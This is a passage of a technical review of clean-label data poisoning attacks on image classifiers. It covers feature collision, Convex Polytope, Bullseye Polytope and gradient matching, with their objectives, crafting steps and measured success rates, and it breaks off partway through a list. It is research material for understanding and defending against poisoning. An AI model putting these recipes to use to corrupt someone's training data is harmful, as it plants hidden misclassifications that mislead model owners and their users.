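The first test used one poison made from a frog photograph, with an airplane as the target. The optimisation worked, giving the poison and the airplane almost the same features in the clean network. The attack failed because retraining moved the poison's features back among those of the frogs and left the target's among those of the airplanes. The boundary in the final layer hardly moved.

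Shafahi and colleagues explain that the collision depends on imperfections in the network's early layers, which detect simple patterns in small patches of the image. The alterations exploit these imperfections to make a frog register as an airplane. When the early layers can change, training on the poison with its correct label corrects the imperfections and undoes the collision.

Extending the calculation for the frozen extractor to all the network's parameters shows why training raises the target's "frog" score less than the poison's. Let g(x) be the gradient of the "frog" score with respect to those parameters. To a first approximation, a training step on the poison raises its own score by η‖g(x_p)‖² and the target's by ηg(x_p)·g(x_t). The final layer's part of g is f(x), which is nearly the same for both images. But the earlier layers' parts also depend on the pixels and the patterns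 they activate, which differ between a frog and an airplane. Training can therefore raise the poison's score through the earlier layers with much less effect on the target. Once the network classifies the poison correctly, the poison's loss is small and it has little further influence on the boundary.

#### Fifty poisons and a faint overlay

To keep the poisons and the target together during training, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it:

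x_b ← γx_t + (1 − γ)x_b

Watermarking blends a faint copy of the target image into the frog image used as poison. The opacity γ was 20% or 30%. At 30%, each colour value is a weighted average, 30% from the target and 70% from the frog. The poison therefore shares some visible structure with the target, which the network cannot easily learn to ignore.

The attack also used many poisons, each made from a different base image. To resist it, the network would have to learn features that separate the target from all the poisons. With 50 poisons, about 0.1% of the training data, roughly 60% of attacks on bird targets with dog poisons succeeded. The rate was 53% for airplane targets with frog poisons. Success increased as the number of poisons rose from 1 to 70, and was lower at 20% opacity than at 30%.

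These rates come from 30 targets per setting, so a 60% success rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Shafahi and colleagues also attacked the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, and succeeded 70% of the time. The improvement over 53% could be due to chance in samples this small, although Xu and colleagues later found the same tendency in larger tests.

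Unlike attacks on a frozen extractor, the successful attacks worked by moving the target's features. As training returned the poisons to the frog region of feature space, it pulled the target airplane along with them. The final boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree, even with 50 poisons.

In a further test on one airplane, Shafahi and colleagues removed one component of the attack at a time. The attack failed when they left out the overlay, when they did not optimise the poisons' features to match the target's, and when they made all 50 poisons from the same image of a frog. In the last case, training on many altered versions of one image seems to have worked as ordinary adversarial training, making the network robust to the alterations. The test covers only one target, but Huang and colleagues also describe the overlay as critical to the attack's success.

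### Is a 30% overlay still clean-label?

The answer depends on whether "clean-label" refers to the label a person would choose or to the size of the change.

Shafahi and colleagues argue that a reviewer who sees a small, slightly murky picture of a frog will label it "frog", especially without knowing the target or seeing the other poisons beside it. They judged from example images, not from tests with human reviewers, that a 30% overlay is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 images and a 50% overlay is noticeable. They concede that the frog poisons "do not always look clean", unlike most of the dog poisons made for bird targets. CIFAR-10 photographs are blurry and only 32 pixels wide, so the same overlay would probably be easier to see in a full-size photograph.

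The overlay is far too strong to meet the usual perturbation bound of 8/255. Blending changes each colour value by γ times the difference between the target and the base, so a 30% overlay changes a value by 30 levels where the two images differ by 100. The largest possible change is 76. Only an opacity of about 3% or less would guarantee a change within 8/255 for any pair of images. The input-distance term does not limit this change, because it measures the poison's distance from the blended image, not from the original photograph.

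When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the end-to-end attack, its success rate fell from 92% to 7% once they limited the poison perturbations to 8/255. A watermarked poison may well be correctly labeled, but the attack seems to need larger changes to the image than later research would allow if it is to succeed against a network whose layers are all trained.

Shafahi and colleagues also suggest images that contain two objects, such as a frog with the target airplane flying in the background. A person could reasonably label that picture "frog" even if the airplane were fully visible, so the picture would meet the human standard while violating any pixel limit.

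### What the attack assumes

The poisons must come from the class that the attacker wants the victim to predict. Training extends the region of feature space labelled "dog" around the bird, so altered dog photographs can only make the victim classify the bird as a dog. Huang and colleagues criticise feature collision for this lack of flexibility, which MetaPoison avoids. However, the collision objective is easy to adapt to other attacks. Hidden-trigger backdoors use it with an image that carries a trigger in place of the single target.

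Feature collision also requires the extractor to stay nearly the same while the victim trains. A frozen extractor doesn't change at all. In the end-to-end experiments, the assumption was a reasonable approximation because Shafahi and colleagues started with a network already trained on all the clean images and retrained it at the small step size used at the end of its original training. The assumption fails when the victim trains from scratch, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that only about 1% of feature-collision attacks succeeded in that setting.

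Finally, the attacker needs to know the extractor, which is realistic when the victim uses a public one. If the victim uses a different extractor, a collision in the attacker's copy is little evidence of a collision in the victim's. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of their altered images on average, but usually not as the class of the picture whose features they imitated. Goldblum and colleagues describe a variant called BlackCard that transfers better to unknown models. It adds terms to the objective that keep the poison's predicted label the same as the base image's while pushing its features away from the base's.

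An attacker who is unsure which feature extractor the victim uses can instead try to make the poison collide with the target in several surrogate networks at once. Zhu and colleagues tried this and found two problems. Each network adds hundreds or thousands of features to match, and the optimiser often matched them by drawing the target into the poison. In one example, photographs of hooks acquired a fish's tail or almost an entire fish, which a human reviewer would notice. The poisons could also match the target in every surrogate but remain some distance from it in the victim's network, where the classifier might place its boundary between them.

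## Surrounding the target with several poisons

Feature collisions transfer poorly between networks and can leave visible traces of the target in the poisons. Zhu and colleagues therefore proposed an attack called Convex Polytope, which has a looser requirement. The poisons must together surround the target, but no single poison has to match it.

### The convex-hull argument

A convex combination of several points is a weighted average with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a filled triangle. The hull of any finite set of points is a convex polytope.

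As before, the victim's final layer computes a score s(x) = w·f(x) + c, which is positive for "dog". Let x₁, …, x_k be the poisons, and suppose the target's features are a convex combination of theirs, f(x_t) = Σⱼ aⱼf(xⱼ). Then

s(x_t) = w·Σⱼ aⱼf(xⱼ) + c = Σⱼ aⱼ(w·f(xⱼ) + c) = Σⱼ aⱼs(xⱼ)

The constant c can move inside the sum because the weights aⱼ sum to one. If every poison has a positive score, the target's score is an average of positive numbers, so the classifier labels the target "dog" too. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the "dog" score and the score of every other class.

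Suppose an extractor has only two features, the target bird is at (2, 2), and two dog poisons are at (1, 3) and (3, 1). The bird is at the midpoint of the poisons, so its score is ½s(1, 3) + ½s(3, 1). Any straight line that has both poisons on its "dog" side therefore has the bird on that side too. Each poison is about 1.4 units from the bird. Poisons at (2, 2.5) and (2.2, 2.5) would be only about 0.5 units away, but the victim could separate them from the bird with a horizontal line at height 2.25.

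Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target is outside the hull, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "dog" and the target something else. Surrounding the target is therefore the weakest condition on the poisons' features that works against every linear classifier. But the victim trains only one classifier, so an attack can succeed even if the target is a little outside the hull.

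In practice the target nearly always is outside it. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, while the feature space has hundreds or thousands, so almost any difference between the surrogate and the victim moves the target off the hull. If r is the gap between the target's features and the weighted average, the score becomes

s(x_t) = Σⱼ aⱼs(xⱼ) + w·r

The target still gets the label "dog" if the poisons' average score is greater than ‖w‖‖r‖. Feature collision requires the target to be within a certain distance of a single poison, while Convex Polytope lets it be within that distance of any point in the hull. This larger region allows for more error in the surrogates.

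### Convex Polytope

The attacker has m surrogate extractors, f₁ to f_m, and looks for poisons that solve

minimise over x, a: ½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x_t) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼfᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(x_t)‖²

Each poison xⱼ must stay within ε of its base image, and the coefficients aᵢⱼ must be non-negative and sum to one for each surrogate. Dividing by ‖fᵢ(x_t)‖² prevents surrogates with large feature values from dominating the total. The coefficients can differ between surrogates, so the target may be close to one poison in one network and halfway between two other poisons in a second.

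The algorithm starts from the base images and equal coefficients, and repeats three steps:

1. With the poisons fixed, find the best coefficients for each surrogate. This is itself an iterative optimisation.
2. With the coefficients fixed, take one gradient step on the poisons' pixels.
3. Clip every colour value to within ε of the original.

More surrogates make the poisons more likely to work on an unseen network, but use more memory. Zhu and colleagues add variety with dropout, which switches off each neuron with a fixed probability and scales up the rest to compensate. Each iteration then uses a slightly different version of every surrogate.

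#### Tests with a frozen extractor

Zhu and colleagues pretrained their networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. The victim then trained a new final layer on 500 other images, 50 from each class. Five of the 50 ship images were poisons, intended to make the victim's network classify a particular frog as a ship. The researchers repeated the attack on 50 frogs, with ε = 0.1, or 25.5/255.

The attacker had 18 surrogates, from six architectures trained at three dropout rates each. Six victims shared an architecture with the surrogates but had different parameters, and two had new architectures. Feature collision against the same ensemble did not succeed more than half the time on any victim, while Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more on most of them. The comparison was not quite even, because only Convex Polytope had a strict perturbation bound, as Schwarzschild and colleagues point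 out.

The set-up favored the attacker in other ways. Zhu and colleagues chose the victim's settings so that the final layer would overfit the 500 images, which makes it more likely to fit the poisons. Pretraining and fine-tuning used different images but the same ten classes. The surrogates were trained on the same 48,000 images as the victim's extractor. When they trained the surrogates and victims on separate halves of those images, the attack still worked on some victims, more often on large networks than on small ones.

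### Bullseye Polytope

Convex Polytope's objective is zero once the target is just inside the hull, so the optimisation doesn't move it further in. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bullseye Polytope* that the target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference in the victim's network can put it outside the hull.

In the two-feature example, with the same poisons at (1, 3) and (3, 1), a bird at (1.2, 2.8) has coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1. It is on the segment, so the objective is zero, just as it is at the midpoint. If the bird is 0.3 units further left and 0.3 higher in the victim's network, it is at (0.9, 3.1), past the first poison, and the victim can separate it from both poisons with a line. The same shift from the midpoint would leave the bird well inside the segment. Uneven coefficients also make the target's score depend heavily on one poison, which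 the victim may misclassify.

Bullseye Polytope fixes every coefficient at 1/k:

minimise over x: ½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x_t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(x_t)‖²

The objective is now zero only if the target is at the poisons' average position in every surrogate. The algorithm no longer has to find coefficients, so its first step is unnecessary, and each iteration consists of a gradient step and a clip.

#### How it differs from feature collision

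Zhu and colleagues described ensemble feature collision as the special case of Convex Polytope with equal coefficients. Aghakhani and colleagues correct this. Write zⱼ for a poison's features, z_t for the target's and z̄ for the poisons' average. Then

(1/k) Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − z_t‖² = ‖z̄ − z_t‖² + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − z̄‖²

Feature collision minimises the left side, while Bullseye Polytope minimises only the first term on the right. The other term measures the poisons' spread. Feature collision shrinks that too, drawing each poison towards the target. Bullseye Polytope lets the poisons stay far apart as long as their average is close to the target.

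#### Does centring explain the improvement?

Fixing the coefficients at any values would remove the search for them, so placing the target at the centre might have contributed little to the benefit. Aghakhani and colleagues tested nine sets of unequal fixed coefficients and ranked them by entropy, which is highest when the coefficients are equal (log₂5 ≈ 2.32 for five). More even sets generally succeeded more often, especially on victims with unfamiliar architectures. The coefficients found by Convex Polytope had an average entropy of about 1.70, roughly that of three equally weighted poisons. They started equal but immediately skewed towards the poisons closest to the target.

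Aghakhani and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Training shuffles the data, so the order of the poisons should not matter, and by a theorem about functions of sets, any function that ignores order can be written in terms of an average of some representation of the set's members. But that representation need not be the surrogate's features, and they acknowledge that the argument is not a formal proof. The experiment with unequal coefficients is better evidence.

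#### Speed

Aghakhani and colleagues timed both attacks on NVIDIA Titan RTX graphics cards. They also tested a variant of Bullseye Polytope that computes the poisons' features three times per iteration, with dropout switching off different neurons each time, and averages the results. Fixed coefficients make the objective more sensitive to dropout's randomness, and averaging reduces that sensitivity.

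| Victim's training | Poisons | Iterations | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope | Bullseye Polytope, three draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 5 | 4,000 | 1,002 min | 47 min | 88 min |
| Final layer only | 10 | 800 | 603 min | 7 min | not given |
| All layers | 5 | 1,500 | 1,180 min | 15 min | 98 min |

In the first test, Convex Polytope took about 17 hours per target, about 15 of them spent finding coefficients. Bullseye Polytope was 21 times as fast, or 11 times as fast with three draws. The 15-minute figure in the last row is doubtful, because the paper also describes Convex Polytope as 36 times slower in that test, which would imply about 33 minutes.

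Aghakhani and colleagues did not try to speed up the coefficient search, although they thought it possible, for example by checking for progress less often. Some of the gap may therefore come from an inefficient implementation, but other researchers have found a similar gap. On a newer graphics card, Xu and colleagues measured more than an hour per attack for Convex Polytope, 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope and 40 seconds for feature collision. They needed thousands of attacks, so they left Convex Polytope out of their study.

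#### Success against a frozen extractor

Bullseye Polytope's gain in success rate was smaller than its gain in speed. Aghakhani and colleagues repeated Zhu and colleagues' experiment with the same frogs, ships and 18 surrogates. With three draws, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 7.44 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, averaged over the eight victims and all iterations of the attack. This average favours the attack that converges sooner. After 800 iterations, the success rates were 42.5% for the basic version of Bullseye Polytope and 37.25% for Convex Polytope.

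De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, call Bullseye Polytope a strict improvement over Convex Polytope and test only the newer attack. Bullseye Polytope is faster, but its success rate was hardly higher when the surrogates and the victim's extractor had no training images in common, and both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time. Centring the target in the surrogates' feature spaces is evidently less useful when those spaces poorly approximate the victim's. Bullseye Polytope is much stronger when the attacker knows the extractor exactly, and *SAGE* reports that it succeeded in 95–100% of trials on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons.

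Results also depended on the classes. Aghakhani and colleagues tried all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets per pair and eight victims, using three draws and 800 iterations. The average success rate was 40.83%. Attacks meant to make the victim classify the target as "airplane" succeeded in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for "truck". The frog-to-ship pair used in the main experiments had the highest success rate, with 35 successes out of 40. Those results came from only five frogs, though, and the rate for the full set of 50 was 47.25%.

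### Several photographs of one object

An attacker may know which object they want misclassified but not the exact photograph the model will receive. Aghakhani and colleagues adapted Bullseye Polytope to this case by replacing the target's features with the average features of several photographs of the object. The number of poisons stays the same.

The researchers tested this on photographs of cars taken every three or four degrees as the cars rotated. The attacker wanted the cars classified as frogs. The researchers used only the 14 cars on which clean models were more than 90% accurate, to avoid counting mistakes the models would have made anyway. They made five poisons from evenly spaced views of each car and measured success on views the attack had not used.

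Using five views instead of one raised the success rate by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%, with a frozen extractor, and by 12 points when the victim retrained every layer. With five views, Bullseye Polytope also had a success rate 14 points higher than Convex Polytope's and ran 59 times as fast.

The convex-hull argument guarantees less in this version. If the average of the views is inside the hull and the classifier classifies every poison as a frog, the views' average "frog" score is higher than their average "car" score. At least one view must then score higher for "frog" than for "car", but the others may not. The gain on unseen views is an experimental result and does not follow from the geometry alone.

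### What extra poisons and surrogates cost

Each iteration with five poisons and 18 surrogates takes 90 forward and backward passes. Over 4,000 iterations this comes to 360,000 passes, about as many as 7.5 epochs of training on 48,000 images. Training even one surrogate would normally take longer. The times in the table leave out this training, but an attacker can reuse the same surrogates for any number of targets. The attacker also needs a dataset similar to the victim's, as the tests with separate training images showed.

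Extra poisons add little computation to Bullseye Polytope, which took roughly the same time with ten as with five. They do use up more of the poison budget. Five poisons were 1% of the 500 training images but a tenth of all the ships, and ten would be a fifth. The success rate of Aghakhani and colleagues after 800 iterations rose steadily with the number of poisons:

| Poisons | Attack success rate | Poisons that the victim classified as ships |
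|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 82.33% |
| 5 | 42.5% | 84.45% |
| 7 | 49.5% | 86.57% |
| 10 | 57.75% | 88.98% |

More poisons did not generally bring their average closer to the target. The paper instead explains that attacks mostly failed when the victim's training set contained real frogs very similar to the target. The classifier then learned to label that region "frog", and often misclassified some poisons as frogs too. A larger set of poisons is more likely to outnumber the nearby frogs. The last column of the table also shows that the convex-hull guarantee often did not apply, since it requires the victim to classify every poison as a ship.

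Using several poisons did not make the changes invisible. Zhu and colleagues report that their poisons show almost no pattern from the target, unlike those made by feature collision, but Aghakhani and colleagues concede that the poisons can still look noisy at ε = 0.1. When they lowered the bound to 0.03, or about 8/255, the success rate with five poisons fell from 42.5% to 33%, and at 0.01 it was 4.5%. Raising the bound above 0.05 made little difference, which fits their explanation that real frogs near the target were the main obstacle.

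### When the victim retrains the extractor

The convex-hull argument is about the feature space in which the victim's final classifier works. If the victim retrains every layer, the extractor f becomes a new function f′. The attacker made f(x_t) close to an average of the poisons' features under f, but f′(x_t) may not be close to the corresponding average under f′. The target may therefore move out of the hull even if the attacker knew f perfectly.

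Training on the poisons can also weaken the attack. All the poisons are ships, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that a deep network can learn to tell altered ships from frogs well enough to classify the target correctly. When they surrounded the target only in the last layer's feature space, almost every attack on a fully retrained network failed. The success rate was zero on ResNet50, although the attacker had surrogates with that architecture. It was highest on ResNet18, a smaller network the surrogates did not include.

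They had more success with a multi-layer version of the attack. It divides each surrogate into blocks and adds up the Convex Polytope objective over the features at the end of every block:

minimise over x, a: Σₗ Σᵢ ‖fᵢₗ(x_t) − Σⱼ aᵢₗⱼfᵢₗ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢₗ(x_t)‖²

Here fᵢₗ is the part of surrogate i up to block l, and each block has its own coefficients. Zhu and colleagues reason that a classifier using earlier features would be less accurate, so the target is more likely to lie away from the other frogs in those features. Cutting networks off at different depths also makes the surrogates more varied. However, the layers after an early block are nonlinear, so surrounding the target at that block does not guarantee any particular label.

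The multi-layer attack used 12 surrogates from four architectures. It succeeded more than 60% of the time on each victim that shared an architecture with the surrogates, but rarely on GoogLeNet, whose design is very different. Aghakhani and colleagues applied the same multi-layer approach to Bullseye Polytope. Neither attack worked on GoogLeNet, but averaged over eight victims, Bullseye Polytope's success rate after 1,500 iterations was 18.25 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, and 26.75 points higher with three draws. These gains were much larger than with a frozen extractor. A target near the centre of the hull can move further before leaving it, which may help when training changes the features.

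In all these tests, the victim started from pretrained parameters and retrained with a small step size on 500 images, which limited how much the features could change. Further training may weaken such attacks. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) says the effects of feature collision gradually wear off if the victim later retrains the network on new clean data.

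## Matching the gradient of the target

Feature collision and its successors depend on a feature space that changes when the victim trains the feature extractor. Witches' Brew (Geiping et al.) proposed gradient matching, which uses the training gradient instead. The attacker alters the poisons so that training on them moves the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would.

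### The objective

If the clean-label rule allowed the bird photograph x_t into the training data with the label "dog", it would contribute this gradient:

g_adv(θ) = ∇_θ L(F(x_t, θ), y_adv)

The attacker instead alters some dog photographs so that their gradients, computed with the correct label, add up to something similar:

g_poison(θ, Δ) = Σⱼ ∇_θ L(F(xⱼ + Δⱼ, θ), yⱼ)

If the two gradients agreed throughout training, every step that reduced the poisons' loss would also reduce the adversarial loss. Geiping and colleagues considered an exact match infeasible, because the size of gradients varies greatly over the course of training. They match only the direction, by minimising

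B(Δ, θ) = 1 − (g_adv · g_poison) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_poison‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so B ranges from 0 (best for the attacker) to 2.

The attacker takes one network trained on clean data and keeps its parameters fixed. Each update moves the poisons' pixels in the direction that reduces B, then clips every colour value to within ε of the original. B contains a gradient with respect to the parameters, so differentiating it with respect to the pixels requires second derivatives, but the calculation uses no clean images.

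Geiping and colleagues say their attack takes computation on the order of one epoch of training. Their standard settings are 250 updates from each of eight random starting points. For 500 CIFAR-10 poisons, this means processing 8 × 250 × 500 = 1 million images, as many as in 20 epochs. For ImageNet, where 0.1% of the training set is about 1,300 images, it means about two epochs. Each image takes more computation than in ordinary training because the attack uses second derivatives, but the total is still far below MetaPoison's 8,900 epochs.

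### An example with two parameters

Suppose a network has only two parameters, and at their current values g_adv = (3, 4). The unaltered dog photographs have a total gradient of (4, −3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so the cosine similarity is 0 and B = 1. Training on these photographs would have almost no effect on the adversarial loss.

The attacker now changes the pixels until the total gradient is (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and B = 0.04. With a step size of 0.01, a training step on the poisons changes the parameters by (−0.04, −0.03). To a first approximation, the adversarial loss changes by

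3 × (−0.04) + 4 × (−0.03) = −0.24

A step on the mislabelled bird itself would have changed it by −0.25.

No single poison has to match g_adv closely. Two poisons with gradients (4, 0) and (0, 3) have cosine similarities of only 0.6 and 0.8 with g_adv, but the sum of their gradients has a similarity of 0.96.

Cosine similarity also ignores the gradients' lengths. If the poisons' gradient shrinks from (4, 3) to (0.4, 0.3), B stays at 0.04, while the ordinary distance from (3, 4) grows from about 1.4 to 4.5. When Geiping and colleagues minimised squared distance instead of B, the success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 91.25% to 61.25%. Squared distance worked better only on versions of the network with less than a quarter of the usual width.

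#### The relation to feature collision

In a final layer that separates dogs from birds, the weight gradient for an example labelled "dog" is a negative multiple of the example's features, f(x). Two such gradients therefore point in the same direction exactly when the feature vectors do. Feature collision makes the poison's features resemble the target's, so it also aligns their gradients in that layer, as *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes in proposing a defence. Gradient matching aligns the gradients for the parameters of every layer, which matters when the victim trains them all.

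### Restarts and augmentation

Pixel optimisation can get stuck in a poor solution, so Geiping and colleagues start it several times from different random perturbations and keep the set of poisons with the lowest B. An attacker can therefore use more computation to make the attack more reliable, without needing additional networks. Reducing the number of updates from 250 to 50 lowered the success rate on ResNet-18 to 40%.

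Random data augmentation is a more serious obstacle, because the network rarely receives a poison exactly as the attacker made it. The attacker's small pixel changes may no longer produce the intended gradient after the image is shifted by two pixels.

Geiping and colleagues therefore also apply random shifts, crops and flips to the poisons during crafting. They resample each altered image with bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. This operation is differentiable, so the attacker can trace the gradient of B back through it to the original pixels. Over many updates, the optimisation tends to produce changes that keep the gradients aligned under most of the random transformations.

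They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1% and ε = 16/255:

| Surrogates | Augmentation while crafting | Augmentation by the victim | Attack success rate (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% |
| 1 | no | yes | 32.5% (± 12.3) |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% (± 6.1) |

Ordinary augmentation by the victim thus defeated about two thirds of the attacks, and adding augmentation to the crafting procedure restored most of the lost success. An ensemble of eight surrogates without augmentation succeeded 78.75% of the time. The paper says this test used victims that did not augment their data, but that may be a misprint, since a single surrogate had already succeeded every time against such victims. Geiping and colleagues concluded that augmentation could replace a large ensemble without extra computation.

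### Why aligned gradients can be enough

Geiping and colleagues adapt a classical result on gradient descent to explain how normal training on the poisoned data could minimise the attacker's loss. Let g_train be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss and γ its angle to g_adv. Assume that g_adv does not change too abruptly, so that its values at any two parameter settings differ by at most K times the distance between the settings. A training step of size α then satisfies

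L_adv(after) ≤ L_adv(before) − α‖g_adv‖‖g_train‖ cos γ + ½Kα²‖g_train‖²

The middle term is the reduction in adversarial loss that the alignment predicts. The last term allows for the fact that g_adv changes along the way. The adversarial loss is certain to fall if the middle term is larger, which requires a positive cosine and a small enough step:

αK < 2 cos γ · ‖g_adv‖/‖g_train‖

The paper's proposition uses a stricter constant than 2. Its printed statement inverts the ratio of gradient lengths, but the proof has the ratio correct.

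The proposition also shows that the length of g_adv tends to zero if the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number and the step sizes don't shrink too quickly. Training then approaches a stationary point of the adversarial loss, where, to first order, small changes in the parameters no longer reduce the loss. Such a point need not be a minimum, and the loss there could still be too high for the network to classify the bird as a dog. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset, whereas real victims use random batches and usually momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

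### One set of parameters, a whole training run

The proposition requires alignment at almost every step, which Geiping and colleagues call the strongest assumption in their argument. The attacker optimises alignment only for the parameters of the finished surrogate, but the victim starts from different random parameters and passes through tens of thousands of settings that the attacker never used.

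They offer a partial reason why alignment might carry over. If the attacker could change the pixels without limit, the best poison would be a copy of the target photograph, whose gradient with the label "dog" equals g_adv for any parameters. A small perturbation bound rules out such a copy, so how far alignment persists has to be tested by experiment.

Geiping and colleagues measured the cosine between g_adv and the gradient of each training batch for a ResNet-18. Early in training it was positive on both clean and poisoned data. Later it stayed positive on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data, meaning that normal training worked against the attacker. The average cosine was small because most of each batch is clean. With 1% of the data poisoned, a batch of 128 images contains 1.3 poisons on average, and more than a quarter of batches contain none.

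Longer training seems to weaken the attack. Geiping and colleagues trained their victims for 40 epochs. When He, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained victims for 160 epochs in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, with the same budget and bound, gradient matching succeeded 72.9% of the time on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference from the original results to the number of epochs, and when they compared the two schedules themselves, the success rate was also lower at 160 epochs.

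#### Aiming at the worst nearby model

He and colleagues modified gradient matching to make it less dependent on the surrogate's exact parameters. Before computing g_adv, the attacker moves the parameters a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the adversarial loss fastest:

θ′ = θ + ρ · g_adv(θ)/‖g_adv(θ)‖

The attacker then matches the poisons' gradient to g_adv(θ′) instead of g_adv(θ). The shifted network approximates the nearby model on which the attack works worst, so poisons made for it should also work on less difficult models. This adds little computation because the attacker computes g_adv(θ′) once and reuses it for every update.

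With 1% of the data poisoned, the modification raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 80.1% at ε = 16/255 and from 35.4% to 48.4% at 8/255. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where the rate rose from 62.1% to 86.8% at 8/255. But the distance ρ must be small. At ρ = 0.5, ten times the standard value, the attack did worse than ordinary gradient matching.

Crafting a set of poisons this way took 157 seconds with one surrogate. An ensemble of eight took ten times as long and raised the success rate from 80% to 87%. The search by He and colleagues stayed near a network of one architecture, and transfer to very different architectures remained weaker. On VGG11, the success rate rose from 42.9% to 47.6%.

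### Four objectives compared

Geiping and colleagues tested whether the objective was responsible for their results. They kept one surrogate, the restarts and the augmentation, and replaced only B with the objective of either Poison Frogs or Bullseye Polytope. They ran MetaPoison with its own code and its ensemble of 24 surrogates. They trained every victim from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1%.

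| Objective | Six-layer network, ε = 32/255 | ResNet-18, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Poison Frogs | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

Both feature-space objectives worked on the shallow network, where the bound was also looser, but almost never worked on the deeper one. The restarts and augmentation therefore cannot explain why gradient matching succeeded on ResNet-18.

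The comparison with MetaPoison is less fair, because Huang and colleagues had tuned its settings for a bound of 8/255 plus recolouring. On the six-layer network, MetaPoison did worse at 32/255 than at 16/255, so the table gives its result at 16/255. Better tuning might have improved that result. Later, He and colleagues obtained the same 42.5% for MetaPoison on ResNet-18, and 28.1% at 8/255, where gradient matching reached 35.4%. The advantage of gradient matching was therefore much smaller at the bound MetaPoison was tuned for.

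Feature-space attacks sometimes work against from-scratch training. Xu and colleagues attacked VGG-13 networks trained on CIFAR-10, trying to make them misclassify targets as "bird". Bullseye Polytope succeeded 66% of the time on the targets that clean networks found hardest to classify, but never on the easiest. Gradient matching succeeded every time on the hardest targets and 22% of the time on the easiest.

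### What makes a target hard to match

Xu and colleagues also used g_adv to predict which wrong labels would be easy to induce for a given target. Starting from a clean network, they measured how large a single step along −g_adv had to be before the network gave the target the wrong label:

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which F(x_t, θ − ηg_adv) gives y_adv

Gradient matching imitates this step, so a large δ should mean a difficult attack. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong label that gradient matching induced most often with the one it induced least often. The easier label had the smaller average δ in every class except cats and horses. For airplanes, the easiest label had an average δ of 0.105 and a success rate of 74%, while the hardest had 0.119 and 57%. The differences in average δ were small compared with the variation between individual photographs,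 so δ is only a rough guide, but it can be computed without running an attack.

Attacking several targets at once is harder, because the poisons must match a separate gradient for each. With a budget of 1%, Geiping and colleagues' success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. With sixteen targets, the rate was 18%, or about three successes in total, even with a larger budget of 4%.

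### ImageNet

Gradient matching needs only one trained network and the images it will alter, so an attacker can poison ImageNet without training an ImageNet classifier. Geiping and colleagues downloaded standard pretrained networks and made each poisoned dataset in less than four GPU hours. They estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU days, at least 3,000 times as much.

They then trained new ResNet-18 networks from scratch on the poisoned data. With a budget of 0.05%, or about 640 images, and ε = 8/255, 80% of attacks succeeded, though the sample was small, with ten targets and one victim network for each. The attack also worked on other common architectures at a budget of 0.1% and ε = 16/255.

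The pretrained networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the victims, but real attackers may not have access to the victim's exact data. To test whether this matters, Geiping and colleagues trained victims on random subsets of the poisoned data, which also removed some of the poisons. Three of five attacks succeeded when the victim used 30% of the data, and all five when it used half. When the surrogate was also trained on only a random subset, three of five attacks succeeded at 30% and four of five at half. Exact knowledge of the training set therefore seems unnecessary, although five runs are too few to show precisely how much the success rate drops without it.

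#### Google Cloud AutoML

The black-box result was weaker. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to Google Cloud AutoML, the commercial service where Huang and colleagues had tested MetaPoison with CIFAR-10. They used the first of their ten cases, in which altered photographs of Labrador retrievers should make the model classify a particular otter as a Labrador. The budget was 0.1%, but they raised the bound to 32/255, four times that of their main ImageNet result.

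The service trained five models on this data. "Labrador retriever" was among the five most probable labels for the otter in all of them, but it was the top prediction in only one. The success rate by the usual definition was therefore 20%, measured on a single target. The poisons clearly affected the unknown model, since Labrador would be an unlikely prediction for an otter among a thousand classes, but the effect was usually too small to change the top prediction.

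### Replacing the second derivative

Gradient matching still needs a second derivative at every update. Suppose the attacker maximises the plain product g_adv · g_poison without dividing by the lengths. The pixels should then move in the direction

Mᵀ g_adv

where M is, as before, the matrix of mixed second derivatives, here for the poisons' loss. Apart from the missing inverse Hessian, this is the direction that influence functions give.

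Zheng and Li (2021), in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, approximate this product with ordinary gradients. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Take a small step that makes the surrogate more likely to give the target the wrong label, θ′ = θ − αg_adv, with α = 0.001.
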